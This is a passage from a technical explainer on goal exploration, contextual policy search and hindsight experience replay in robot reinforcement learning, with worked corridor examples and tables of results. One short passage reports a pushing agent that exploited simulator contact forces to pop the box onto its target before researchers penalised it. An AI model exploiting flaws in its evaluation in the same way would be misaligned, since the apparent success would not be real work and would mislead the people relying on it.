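| Minecraft: cart (count) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 162 | 360 | 787 |
| Robot: left joystick | 4.7 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| Robot: right joystick | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 11 | 18 | 17 |
| Robot: ball | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
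| Robot: light | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

The 3% for blocks amounts to zero, because an agent that never breaks a block still counts as having reached the combination it started with. That is one of the 32 possible combinations of broken and unbroken blocks, or about 3%.

Results for the hardest objects varied a lot between agents, which the medians don't show. At least a quarter of the learning-progress agents explored practically none of the toy's positions, while the best explored about 60%. In Minecraft, the middle half of these agents ranged from 56 to 886 cart outcomes.

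Agents that chose objects by learning progress explored most objects better than agents that chose at random. Learning progress seems to help mainly by keeping the agent away from things it can't control, because the two kinds of agent explored about equally well when the researchers removed the distractors from the simulated arm's world. In the two simulated worlds, a person who already knows the correct order of objects can do at least as well by writing it down. On the physical robot, though, the learning-progress agents did better with the right joystick and the sounds.

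Broad exploration also did not give precise control. After training agents in Minecraft, the researchers tested whether they could move the cart to 1,000 target positions. The median learning-progress agent succeeded on 11% of them, and the median agent with the designed order succeeded on 17%. Agents that had practised only cart goals succeeded on none.

### Why practising only the final object failed

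The agents with only the final object as their goal did about as badly as agents that moved at random. This is because, until the cart first moves, every run in their archives has the same cart outcome and so gets the same score for a given cart goal. The search therefore can't rank a run that nearly reached the blocks above one that fell into the water.

Waiting for a random policy to reach the goal by chance doesn't work either. In Minecraft, random policies found the pickaxe in 0.04% of runs, broke a block in 0.00025% (two runs in 800,000), and never moved the cart.

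Goals for easier objects lead to such discoveries much more often. Forestier and colleagues measured how often pursuing one object moved the next one:

| Setting | Object of the goal | Object that moved | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | Hand | Magnetic stick | 1.5% |
| Arm | Magnetic stick | Magnetic toy | 0.1% |
| Minecraft | Agent's own position | Pickaxe | 10% |
| Minecraft | Pickaxe | Blocks | 1% |
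| Minecraft | Blocks | Cart | 8% |
| Robot | Left joystick | Right joystick | 3.3% |
| Robot | Right joystick | Toy robot | 23% |

Even 0.1% is enough when an agent makes tens of thousands of runs. Once the toy has moved in a single run, that run stands out for some toy goals, and the agent can retrieve it and vary it. (The 2017 robot experiment had a different setup, so its percentages aren't comparable with these.)

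Pursuing goals for the easiest object does not always help a robot reach harder ones. On the physical robot, random movements hit the left joystick in 2.9% of runs, but movements aimed at hand-position goals hit it in only 0.2%.

### Did reuse cause the gains?

None of the six conditions removes only the reuse of runs across goals. The agents with random actions don't retrieve old runs, but they also have no goals and no mutation, so comparing them with the other agents can't isolate the effect of reuse. The agents with only the final object could have used runs from other goals but never pursued any, so that condition removes varied practice, not the ability to reuse runs.

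Reuse must still matter for the hardest objects. In the simulated arm's world, the toy first moves while the agent is trying to do something with the stick. An agent that could not retrieve that run for a toy goal would, like the agents that failed, have no example of a moving toy to start from.

A direct test of reuse would keep the choice of objects and the mutation, but let the agent retrieve only runs it had made for the same object. Forestier and colleagues didn't run this test, so their results show that a method with reuse works, but not how much of the gain comes from reuse.

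### Rescoring old throws for new targets

Better evidence on that question comes from *contextual policy search*, a related area of robotics research. A typical problem is to throw a ball at a target whose position changes from throw to throw. An upper-level policy takes the target's position as input and outputs the parameters θ of a throw. In this literature, "context" includes both the target and the starting situation.

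In *Data-Efficient Generalization of Robot Skills with Contextual Policy Search*, Kupcsik, Deisenroth and colleagues (2013) scored each throw by a simulated four-jointed robot for many targets instead of one. The robot had to hit targets 5 to 15 metres away without falling over. Their baseline method gives more weight to throws with higher rewards, then fits the upper-level policy to the weighted throws. It usually needed about 5,000 throws and sometimes got stuck with a poor policy. When they also scored the throws for random targets, the method always reached a good policy.

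Even with rescoring, it learned more slowly than a method that learned a model of the robot and the ball and practised mostly on predicted throws. That method needed only 30 to 40 real throws, because its model could estimate what an untried θ would do, while rescoring can only reuse throws that have already happened.

*Factored Contextual Policy Search with Bayesian Optimization* (Karkus, Kupcsik and colleagues, 2016) separates targets from conditions that affect the ball's path, such as wind speed and the ball's starting position. Its learner rescores old throws for new targets but not for new conditions, where it has to rely on the assumption that similar conditions call for similar throws.

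Their method rescores the whole archive whenever a new target arrives. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the reward of any θ for that target, along with how uncertain the prediction is. The learner picks the θ with the highest value of

predicted reward + κ × uncertainty

where a larger κ makes it try unfamiliar throws more often. Nearest-neighbour search can only start from a stored θ, but this method can choose one between the stored ones.

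The test used a simulated cannon with three settings (direction, angle and speed), on terrain with hills that the learner didn't know about. Rescoring brought the learner close to the best possible performance in fewer than 100 shots. The same kind of learner without rescoring, which had to guess how rewards for one target relate to rewards for another, needed more than 300. The rest of the approach was the same, so this is close to a direct test of reuse.

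Pinsler, Karkus and colleagues (2019), in a longer paper with the same title, repeated the cannon experiment and added a learner that reuses less. After each shot, it stores one extra score, for the place where the shot actually landed. Rewards were minus the miss distance, with a small deduction for speed. Dividing the totals for the first 150 shots by 150 gives these averages:

| Learner | Average reward per shot |
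|---|---|
| No rescoring | −7.7 |
| One extra score, for the place hit | −7.4 |
| All old shots rescored for the current target | −3.3 |

The difference between the first two learners is small compared with the variation between repetitions. In separate tests of the learned policies, the extra score helped, but the results varied a lot. This weaker version needs only one additional reward per shot, so it can still help when someone else computes the rewards.

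Rescoring also helped with targets in areas absent from training. The researchers trained the learners on targets in two quarters of the field and tested them on all four. The advantage of rescoring was 3.05 reward points in the familiar quarters and 4.0 in the unfamiliar ones. Some stray shots had landed in the unfamiliar quarters, and the learner could use them when given a target there. Rescoring also did better on three simulated robot tasks, which were pushing a box, sliding a puck and throwing a ball. However, these policies had few adjustable parameters, and Pinsler and colleagues acknowledge that this type of statistical search works poorly with many parameters.

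Both cannon papers point out that if the learner can rescore every shot for every target, and low rewards during practice are acceptable, the target it aims at in practice doesn't matter in itself. Only the choice of θ and the starting conditions affect what it learns. This helps to explain Forestier and colleagues' results. In goal exploration, a practice goal is useful because it determines which stored θ the agent retrieves and varies. Cart goals were useless at first because they gave the agent no reason to choose one θ over another.

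### Uses in chemistry and biology

The "robot" can be any system that someone can set up, run and measure. Forestier and colleagues cite Grizou and colleagues (2020), who explored the behaviour of oil droplets that propel themselves through water. In that study, θ was the set of concentrations of the droplets' ingredients.

*AI-driven automated discovery tools reveal diverse behavioral competencies of biological networks* (Etcheverry et al., 2025) applies goal exploration to computer models of networks of genes and proteins. In each run, the program sets the starting amount of every molecule and simulates the network until it settles. The outcome is the final levels of two chosen molecules, and a goal is a target pair of levels. Combining 30 published models with different pairs of molecules gave 432 systems to explore.

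On average, goal exploration had found a wider range of outcomes after 290 runs than random search over starting amounts had found after 900. In many of these networks, most starting amounts lead to nearly the same final levels, so most runs of random search end there. Goal exploration aims for outcomes across the whole range, so more of its runs target the rare ones. In systems where different starting amounts led to different results, random search did equally well.

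The gap was larger in a second problem, designing a genetic circuit whose activity rises and falls in a steady rhythm. With 5,000 runs each, goal exploration found 1,167 circuits that kept oscillating and random search found 42. Two methods that optimised directly for one target rhythm did worse. An evolutionary algorithm found one oscillating circuit, and gradient descent, which improves a single design in small steps, found none. But gradient descent worked well when it started from the best circuit in the goal-exploration archive. It is sensible to take the same approach to other problems, searching the archive for something close to the goal and then refining it.

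These comparisons don't isolate reuse either, because random search has no goals. A reviewer quoted in the published *Author Response* also pointed out that beating random search is little evidence of how many of the reachable states the method has found. The reviewer noted that for simple networks, one can calculate the full set and compare. Etcheverry and colleagues' article includes tests on two simple models, one of them the reviewer's example. For a large network, where nobody can calculate the full set, an archive can prove that an outcome is reachable but not that a missing one is impossible.

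### Where archive search falls short

**Noisy outcomes.** The archive records one outcome per policy, so a search for the highest score favours lucky runs. Suppose 20 stored policies are erratic and each hits a target only 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of them has a hit on record is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The search will then rank that policy above a dependable one that always misses by a few centimetres. Kupcsik and colleagues warn that judging a policy by a single noisy run, as their baseline method does, can produce "risk-seeking policies". One remedy is to run the best few candidates several more times before relying on one, though this uses up some of the runs that the archive was meant to save. A statistical model that averages over similar runs also helps.

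Forestier and colleagues describe their archive as a set of "frozen task-experts". Each stored θ suits the situation in which the agent used it, and the search can't adapt it to a different one. Their experiments required little adaptation, since the simulated arm's world returned to the same state after every run, and on the physical robot only the toy robot and the ball stayed where the run had left them. They expect their agents to do worse if starting situations vary so much that only a few goals are achievable in each. The agents ignore the context when choosing a goal, so they would often practise something impossible. A neural network trained on the archive might generalise better, and Forestier and colleagues mention earlier work that used goal exploration to fill the replay buffer of a deep reinforcement-learning agent.

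The search cannot combine parts of different runs. Suppose one stored run takes a robot from the door to the table, and another takes it from the table to the window. A search for a policy that goes from the door to the window will find nothing suitable, although the archive contains every step of the route. A planner could choose the table as an intermediate goal and search twice, but it would need a way to identify the table as a useful one. Bootstrapping can join the two runs without a planner.

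## Relabelling transitions to train a goal-conditioned value function

Hindsight experience replay (HER) trains a value function that can combine parts of different runs. It stores individual transitions, relabels copies of them with goals the agent reached, and trains one function Q(s, a, g) on both the originals and the copies. This function estimates the return from taking action a in state s when the goal is g.

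### The algorithm

The designer supplies an off-policy learning algorithm, a reward function and a rule for picking extra goals. The usual reward is −1 for a step after which the goal does not hold and 0 for a step after which it does, so the agent gets the highest return by reaching the goal quickly and staying there. The program of Andrychowicz and colleagues then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a goal g and a starting state.
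2. Run the policy to the end of the episode. At every step, the policy receives the current state and g, joined into one list of numbers.
3. Go back over the run. For each transition, compute the reward r for g and store (s, g, a, r, s′) in the replay buffer.
4. Pick one or more extra goals g′. In the simplest version, there is one, the goal that the run's final state satisfies.
5. For each transition and each g′, compute the reward again and store (s, g′, a, r′, s′) as well.
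6. Draw random batches from the buffer and use them to update Q.

In the simplest version the buffer holds two copies of each transition, one with the commanded goal and one with the achieved goal. Even if the robot fails at every goal it is given, half of the stored runs end in success. (Other rules for picking g′ can work better, as the next section explains.)

For each stored copy, the learner computes the usual Q-learning target, r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, g), where g is the copy's goal. It then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a, g) and the target. If there are only a few possible actions, the learner can check them all to find the maximum, and the algorithm is DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. A robot arm has a continuous range of motor commands, so the learner can't check every one. An *actor-critic* method instead trains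 a second network, the actor π(s, g), to output actions that have high values under the Q-network, or critic. The target becomes r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′, g), g). Andrychowicz and colleagues used the actor-critic algorithm DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) for their robot experiments.

With a discount of 0.98, an agent that never reaches its goal gets a return of −1/(1 − 0.98) = −50, and no return can be above 0. The researchers clip every target to this range so that a badly wrong estimate can't push other estimates outside it.

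### Joining two runs in a corridor

Suppose an agent can step left or right in a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. Each step earns −1, except the step that reaches the goal, which earns 0 and ends the return. The agent keeps its estimates in a table. Every entry starts at −50, and each update replaces the old entry with the target.

In run A, the agent starts in cell 0 with cell 5 as its goal, but only gets to cell 3. Training on this run with cell 5 as the goal changes nothing, because every target is −1 + 0.98 × (−50) = −50, which is already the value in the table.

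Relabelled with goal 3, the same run is a success. Its last step reaches cell 3, so Q(2, right, 3) = 0. The step before that gives Q(1, right, 3) = −1 + 0.98 × 0 = −1, and the first step gives Q(0, right, 3) = −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98. The agent can now get from cell 0 to cell 3 when cell 3 is its goal.

Run B starts in cell 3 and reaches cell 5. Once the agent has learned from run B, the copies of run A that still carry goal 5 become useful:

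| Step | Run | Target for goal 5 | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 → 5 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 3 → 4 | B | −1 + 0.98 × 0 | −1 |
| 2 → 3 | A | −1 + 0.98 × (−1) | −1.98 |
| 1 → 2 | A | −1 + 0.98 × (−1.98) | −2.94 |
| 0 → 1 | A | −1 + 0.98 × (−2.94) | −3.88 |

The agent has never travelled from cell 0 to cell 5 in one run, but Q(0, right, 5) = −3.88 equals the return for doing so. An archive search over the same two runs would find nothing better than run A, which stops two cells short.

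This works only if the learner trains on run A's steps with goal 5, which it does here because 5 was the commanded goal. If the agent had been aiming for cell 3, the simplest version of HER would have stored run A with goal 3 only, and the table would never have connected the two runs. A neural network might still generalize from similar goals to the right value, but nothing guarantees it.

The number of passes also depends on the order of the updates. Working backwards from the goal, as in the table above, takes one pass. Working forwards from cell 0 would take five, because each update moves information back by a single step. Deep learning systems have a further delay because they usually compute targets with a *target network*, a copy of the Q-network that changes more slowly to keep training stable. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) noticed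 that the early learning speed of DDPG with HER was often proportional to how frequently they updated this copy, but updating it too often made training unstable.

### Why Q-learning can use relabelled data

Most off-policy data come from a slightly older version of the policy being trained, so the recorded actions are close to its current choices. Actions in relabelled data can be much further from those choices, because the goal has changed. Plappert and colleagues call such data "extremely off-policy".

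Q-learning can value a step correctly even when the recorded run includes a detour. In a third run in the corridor, the agent starts in cell 2, steps right to cell 3, steps back, and then walks right until it reaches cell 5. To value the first step for goal 5, the update uses the value of the best action in cell 3, which is −1, and gets the correct result, −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98. Adding up the discounted rewards from the run would instead give −3.88, because the sum includes the penalty for a detour that an agent aiming for cell 5 has no reason to make.

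Actor-critic methods avoid the mistake in a similar way, by asking the current actor what it would do next for the relabelled goal. But *multi-step returns*, which add up several recorded rewards before bootstrapping, bring the mistake back. This is unfortunate, because they would also move information backwards faster. Plappert and colleagues warn that HER can't use them without some correction. (Even one-step updates can go wrong when chance affects the outcome, which a later section covers.)

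### The 2017 experiments

Andrychowicz and colleagues began with a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random starting row into a random target row. It gets a reward of −1 per step until the rows match. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent without relabelling will practically never see any other reward. Encouraging it to visit new states doesn't help, because there are too many. DQN alone solved the problem for up to 13 bits, and DQN with HER for up to 50.

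The main experiments used a simulated seven-jointed arm in three tasks:

- **Pushing.** The arm moves a box to a target on the table with its fingers locked.
- **Sliding.** It hits a puck so that the puck stops at a target out of the arm's reach.
- **Pick-and-place.** It lifts a box to a target in the air.

A run counted as a success if the object ended within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen states led to some progress, but only on sliding. With HER, DDPG solved all three tasks almost perfectly, although sliding required a better rule than the simplest one for picking extra goals. Training on eight processor cores took 2.5 hours for pushing and pick-and-place, and 6 hours for sliding.

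The agents had a little help beyond a pure success-or-failure reward. In pick-and-place, half of the training runs started with the box already in the gripper, though the researchers later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. In pushing, the agent learned to press the box into the simulated table so that the simulator's contact forces would pop it out onto the target. The researchers added a penalty to stop this.

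**A single goal.** HER also helped when the goal was the same in every run. This makes sense, because an agent that never reaches a fixed goal has nothing to learn from without relabelling, but can still learn how to move the object from relabelled transitions. Agents learned even faster when the commanded goals varied, so Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend training on many goals even if only one matters. The evidence for this advice is weaker because, as one reviewer of the paper pointed out (NIPS, 2017), the two experiments measured success on different goals. The single fixed goal might just have been a hard one.

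The pick-and-place policy trained in simulation succeeded in two of five trials on a real robot arm. During training it had been given the box's exact position, but on the real robot a separate network estimated the position from a camera image. After retraining with random errors of about 1 cm added to the observations, the policy succeeded in five of five trials.

This is a small test, since a policy that works only 55% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The policy also didn't respond to the real box as it moved. The system estimated the box's position once, at the start, then ran the policy in the simulator and sent the simulated joint angles to the real arm, so the policy couldn't have corrected for the box slipping. Another NIPS reviewer suggested either presenting a clearer robot result or leaving the result out.

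### Binary and shaped rewards

A reward of −1 or 0 doesn't tell the agent whether it is getting closer. The traditional remedy is a *shaped* or dense reward, which changes gradually with progress. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several of the form

r = λ·|g − x|ᵖ − |g − x′|ᵖ

where x and x′ are the object's positions before and after the step, and λ and p are settings. The best one was simply minus the squared distance to the target. To their surprise, DDPG failed on all three tasks with every such reward, with or without HER.

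One of their explanations is that a shaped reward punishes clumsy attempts. Suppose a box lies 0.2 metres from the target, and an untrained arm's push is equally likely to leave it 0.1 or 0.3 metres away. If the reward is minus the squared distance, leaving the box alone earns −0.04 per step, while pushing it earns either −0.01 or −0.09, an average of −0.05. The agent does better by not touching the box, and the researchers saw some agents learn to do this. With the binary reward, all three positions earn −1, so a bad push is no worse than leaving the box alone. They also point out that the shaped reward differs from their aim, which was to have the object near the target at the end.

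Plappert and colleagues' 2018 benchmark shows that this failure is not general. It has four tasks for the same kind of arm and a set of tasks for a simulated hand with 24 joints, such as turning a block, an egg or a pen to a requested angle. They trained DDPG on each task with binary and dense rewards, with and without HER. Every version solved an easy reaching task, and HER with binary rewards did best on the other arm tasks. But HER could also learn from dense rewards, and DDPG without HER usually learned more easily from dense rewards than from binary ones. On the hand tasks, HER again did much better with binary rewards, though it never fully solved the pen task.

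Plappert and colleagues suggest two reasons why binary rewards work better than dense ones. First, the critic only has to separate success from failure, instead of learning a complicated function of distances and angles. Second, a dense reward favours the most direct strategy, even where it would be better to get a firm grip on the object before turning it.

The benchmark is also a useful template for building such a system. Each environment returns the observation, the desired goal and the achieved goal separately at every step, and provides a reward function that the learner can call with any goal. However, Plappert and colleagues found that even partly broken programs sometimes learn the reaching task, so it is a poor test of whether the code works.

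Neither study tested *potential-based* shaping, which keeps the original reward and adds γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ scores how promising a state is. The bonuses largely cancel over a run, so the best policy stays the same. A NIPS reviewer complained that the 2017 paper had not compared HER with this method. With λ = 1, the paper's formula rewards progress in a similar way, but it replaces the success reward instead of adding to it.

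Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) explain in *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* that potential-based shaping has problems of its own. Its guarantee requires the potential to be zero once a run has ended. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal, and a walking robot ends the run by falling over 5 metres away. The potential jumps from −5 to 0, so the robot gets a bonus of 5 for falling. If Φ is positive instead, the robot gets a penalty for ending the run, even by reaching the goal. In their experiments, potential-based shaping combined with HER performed poorly in environments where a run could end early.

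### Policy gradients need a correction

Some popular algorithms have no Q-function to update. A *policy gradient* method runs the current policy, then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. It relies on averages over runs, which are only right if each run appears as often as the current policy would produce it. Relabelling breaks this condition. Run A came from a policy aiming for cell 5, and a policy aiming for cell 3 might produce the same run more or less often.

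Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Policy Gradients*, correct for this with *importance weights*. They multiply each relabelled reward by

∏ₖ π(aₖ | sₖ, g) / π(aₖ | sₖ, g′)

where g′ is now the commanded goal, g is the new one, and the product covers the actions taken before the reward arrived. As before, the probabilities of the world's responses cancel.

Suppose the policy steps right with probability 0.9 when aiming for cell 5, but only 0.6 when aiming for cell 3. It then produces run A with probability 0.9³ = 0.73 when aiming for cell 5 and 0.6³ = 0.22 when aiming for cell 3. The relabelled run therefore appears 3.4 times as often as it would if the policy had been aiming for cell 3, so its weight is 0.22/0.73 = 0.30.

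These products become extreme in long runs. A ratio of 1.2 at each of 50 steps gives a weight of about 9,100, and a ratio of 0.8 gives 0.000014, so a few runs can have far more influence than all the others. Rauber and colleagues found that learning with the exact weights was unstable. They got better results by dividing each weight by the sum of the weights for all runs in the batch, which introduces some bias but makes the estimates steadier.

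They also used a different reward, which is zero until the agent reaches the goal. This reduces computation, because only goals that earn some reward during a run contribute to the update, and these are usually just the places the agent visited. With HER's reward of −1 per step, every goal would contribute.

Rauber and colleagues compared policy gradients with and without hindsight:

| Problem | Result |
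|---|---|
| Flipping 8 bits | Both learned, but hindsight was much faster |
| Flipping 16 bits | Only hindsight did better than chance |
| Grid with one empty room | Both learned, but hindsight was faster |
| Grid with four rooms | Both did badly, but hindsight did better |
| Reaching places in *Ms. Pac-Man* | Hindsight led early on but finished behind |
| Robot arm pushing a box | Hindsight learned good policies, and the plain method did not |

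In the *Ms. Pac-Man* test, the hindsight learner used only three achieved goals per run to save computation, which may be why it fell behind. It did better than the plain method when the batches were smaller and it used all the achieved goals. Removing the importance weights made the results depend more on careful tuning.

Crowder, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) left out the weights altogether in *Hindsight Experience Replay Accelerates Proximal Policy Optimization*. They relabelled the data for PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, and treated the relabelled actions as if the policy had chosen them for the new goal. In simulated predator-prey chases, the method did far better than plain PPO in all but the easiest cases. It also got higher median returns than HER with SAC (soft actor-critic, a successor to DDPG that encourages varied actions) in most of the 12 conditions.

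On the robot arm, though, it learned only the reaching task. Crowder and colleagues think this is because an untrained arm rarely touches the box. When the arm misses the box, the achieved goal is the box's starting position, so relabelling rewards the arm for leaving the box there. PPO keeps only recent runs, so the rare useful pushes soon disappear from its data. Training also became less stable as the policy improved. This fits the theory, because a policy that is nearly certain of its actions gives almost no probability to many of the actions in the relabelled data.

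### What researchers have added since

The 2017 method is still in use. *MEMENTO* (2026), for example, compares its method with SAC plus HER, using the same reward of −1 or 0 and goals from later in each run. Most newer methods keep the relabelling but change how the learner uses it.

*Contrastive reinforcement learning* doesn't need a reward function. Given a state and an action from one run, the critic learns to score a state that the agent reached later in that run higher than states from other runs. The scores indicate how likely an action is to lead to a given goal. In tests with image observations, *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that switching an HER baseline to a contrastive critic improved it more than adding standard image-learning techniques did.

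In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave contrastive agents the same difficult goal in every run, such as putting a peg in a hole. A random policy had no successes in 600,000 attempts at each of the robot tasks. The agents first succeeded after between 3,000 and 16,000 runs, and eventually outperformed agents that practised a mixture of easy and hard goals. SAC with HER rarely reached the goal in this setting.

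The agents in this study still *learned* about many goals, since the updates used states from all over the stored runs. Restricting the policy's updates to the one hard goal made the results worse. What to command and what to train on are therefore separate choices, and the 2017 advice to use many goals seems safer for training. Liu and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for why commanding a single goal works so well.

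A contrastive critic also allows relabelling with PPO without importance weights. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2026) trains only the critic on relabelled goals. The policy update keeps the commanded goal, so its data still come from the current policy. The method did significantly better than earlier contrastive methods on 14 of 18 tasks, but on a group of three continuous-control tasks it scored 0.81 against 0.92 for contrastive SAC. Those three tasks come from a benchmark in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024), which can simulate ten million steps in about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Because simulated data can be replaced that quickly, discarding old runs matters little there, but it would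 matter on a physical robot.

**Learning from intermediate goals.** In *GCHR*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that HER leaves some of the information in a run unused. Their method adds two terms to the policy's training objective. The first encourages the policy to repeat a recorded action when given a goal that the action led to. The second applies when the policy is given the commanded goal. It pulls the policy toward the average of what a slightly older copy outputs for goals that the agent passed through during the run.

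In run A, the agent was aiming for cell 5 and passed through cells 1, 2 and 3. Once it has learned to step right from cell 0 when the goal is one of those cells, the second term makes it more likely to step right when the goal is cell 5 too, even before any run has reached cell 5.

These are the success rates that Lei and colleagues report:

| Task | DDPG + HER | SAC + HER | GCHR |
|---|---|---|---|
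| Arm: reaching | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Arm: pushing | 10.2% | 9.4% | 60.5% |
| Arm: pick-and-place | 15.3% | 10.8% | 35.4% |
| Hand: reaching | 23.4% | 17.6% | 75.5% |

The 10.2% in the pushing row can't be the best DDPG with HER can do, because it solved a very similar pushing task almost perfectly in 2017. Elsewhere in the paper, GCHR itself scores 99.5% on pushing "after training". The scores in the table probably come from an early stage, in which case they show that GCHR learns faster, not that it ends up six times better. Another comparison in the paper shows a smaller advantage. GCHR needed about 4,000 training samples to reach 45% success at pushing and DDPG with HER needed more than 6,000, so GCHR was about 1.5 times as efficient.

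GCHR also assumes that all states satisfying a goal are about equally good starting points for other goals. This is reasonable for a box on a table but less so for a one-legged hopping robot, which can arrive at an intermediate position while toppling over. Serris and colleagues did not test GCHR, but they tested RIS, an older method that also trains the policy to act toward a distant goal as it would toward a nearer one. RIS did well in three of their five environments but, for this reason, did poorly in the two with hopping and walking robots.

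The LG-AC method gives the agent credit for every intermediate goal on a planned route and for the final goal. The critic takes two goals as inputs, the one the policy is pursuing and the one that earns the reward, and the learner can relabel both. The policy receives only the current state and the final goal. Training adjusts the policy to raise the sum of the critic's estimates for all the goals on the route, which favours reaching each goal in a state from which the agent can continue.

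Nearby goals also give a clearer signal. If reaching a goal earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.98, being one step closer to a goal 200 steps away raises the value by about 0.0004, a difference that the critic's errors can easily hide. For a goal ten steps away, the difference is about 0.017. LG-AC had the best average result over the five environments. Its trained policy needs only the final goal, but training relied on a hand-built planner.

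## Choosing which goals to relabel with

Relabelling every stored transition with every goal is rarely practical. A box on a table, for example, has infinitely many possible target positions. Most relabelled copies would also teach the learner very little, because a single step fails almost every goal and gets the same reward each time. HER therefore needs a rule for picking a few useful goals.

### Goals the agent has already reached

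Andrychowicz and colleagues compared four rules in 2017. Take the run in which the corridor agent walked from cell 0 to cell 3, and look at its second step, from cell 1 to cell 2. Other runs have reached cells 4 and 5. Each rule allows different goals for this step:

| Rule | Source of the extra goals | Possible goals for the step 1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final | The last state of the run | 3 |
| Future | k random later states of the same run | 2, 3 |
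| Episode | k random states of the same run | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Random | k random states from all of training so far | 0 to 5 |

With the final and future rules, the recorded run always goes on to reach the new goal. The future rule often picks a goal only a few steps away, so the success reward has to propagate back through only those few steps. The episode rule sometimes picks a place the agent has already left, such as cell 0, and the rest of the run then contains no success. Only the random rule could relabel this step with cell 5, which is how a learner joins two runs. In a large world, though, most random goals have little to do with the step.

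The future rule with k set to 4 or 8 gave the best results on all three robot-arm tasks. With every rule except random, the agent solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly, whatever the value of k, but it came close to perfect on sliding only with the future rule. The researchers also tried goals close to the ones the agent was about to reach, but these worked no better.

Raising k above 8 made the results worse, which Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute to a shortage of transitions with the commanded goal. With k extra copies of each transition, only one in k + 1 keeps that goal. The training program drew 5,120 transitions (40 batches of 128) after every 16 runs. About 1,020 of them had the commanded goal with k = 4, but only about 300 did with k = 16.

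Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, had a similar problem with a different relabelling rule. When they relabelled everything they drew from the buffer, learning was often worse than with no relabelling, so they relabelled only half. They suspect that commanded goals are valuable as hard negative examples, meaning goals the agent tried to reach and missed.

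The case against random goals is weaker than the 2017 results suggest. Eysenbach and colleagues tested six simulated tasks, such as moving a robot hand to a point, and the final rule did worse than random goals on some of them. Random goals were competitive once the researchers tuned the number of network updates per step. Random goals may work better when a robot only has to move its own body, because it soon visits goals all over the space, while a box stays where it is until the robot learns to push it. Combining random and achieved goals can also work well. When Matthews and colleagues tuned HER for a computer game called Craftax-Classic, the best setting added one copy with each kind of goal.

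### Goals closer to the ones you want

Relabelling with achieved goals can be slow to help when the wanted goals are far away. *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation* (Ren, Dong and colleagues, 2019) describes a pushing task in which the box started on one line and the targets lay on another, 30 cm away. With HER, the box stayed around the starting line for many rounds of training, so the relabelled goals did too.

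One remedy is to choose achieved goals more carefully. Curriculum-guided HER, a comparison method in *MHER* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2021), chooses replay goals for both variety and closeness to the commanded goal. The designer must balance the two by hand, and the goals still come only from states the agent has visited.

Ren and colleagues change the commanded goal instead. Their method, *hindsight goal generation*, keeps HER's relabelling as it is and uses past achievements to decide what the agent should attempt next. It looks for positions that the agent can probably reach again and that lie near a wanted goal g. If all runs start in the same place, it picks the achieved position x with the lowest score on

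distance(x, g) − V(x)/L

where V(x) is the estimated return for reaching x, and L sets how many points of return one metre is worth. (If the starting positions differ, another term favours runs that began in a similar place.) Suppose the target is 30 cm from the box and L is 500:

| Achieved position | Distance to target (m) | Estimated return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.25 | −5 | 0.260 |
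| 15 cm | 0.15 | −12 | 0.174 |
| 20 cm | 0.10 | −40 | 0.180 |

The agent practises the 15 cm push next. The 20 cm push ended closer to the target, but its low value suggests that the agent can't yet repeat it reliably. If L were 50, the score would weight ease so heavily that the 5 cm push would score highest. This fits the researchers' finding that the method works for a range of settings as long as L isn't too small. The method takes at most one goal from each run so that one lucky run doesn't supply all the practice goals.

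On eight simulated robot tasks, hindsight goal generation was clearly better than HER on four and about equal on the other four, which were either too easy or too hard to separate the methods. However, the researchers had changed many of these tasks to put the targets far from the start, where a method like this should help most. Hindsight goal generation needs a sensible measure of distance. When a wall stood between the box and the targets, measuring distance around the wall worked much better than in a straight line.

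Goals can also come from a learned model. Yang and colleagues train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. To relabel a stored transition, they start from its real next state and run the current policy toward the commanded goal for five steps inside the model. One of the positions it reaches becomes the new goal. As the policy improves, these simulated steps end closer to the commanded goal, so the new goals also get closer to it.

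Only the goal is predicted in this method. The state, action and next state all come from stored experience, so a bad prediction makes the goal less useful for training the Q-function but doesn't train it on false transitions.

Yang and colleagues' full method learned faster than HER and curriculum-guided HER on five simulated tasks. It also trains the policy to copy recorded actions for the relabelled goals, which accounts for part of the gain. When the researchers tested the model-based goals without this training on three tasks, the policy still learned faster than it did with HER. But all five tasks involved moving a point or a robot arm to a target, and none involved pushing an object, whose movements are harder to predict.

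### Finding the task that a run was good for

The rules so far assume that a run either achieves a goal or doesn't. Suppose a task is instead a set of weights on a walking robot's speed, height and energy use. Every run earns some reward under every set of weights, so there is no achieved goal to relabel it with.

Eysenbach and colleagues solve this problem with *inverse reinforcement learning*, as do Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020) in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*. This method starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. To relabel a run, the learner treats it as the work of an expert and infers which task the expert was probably pursuing.

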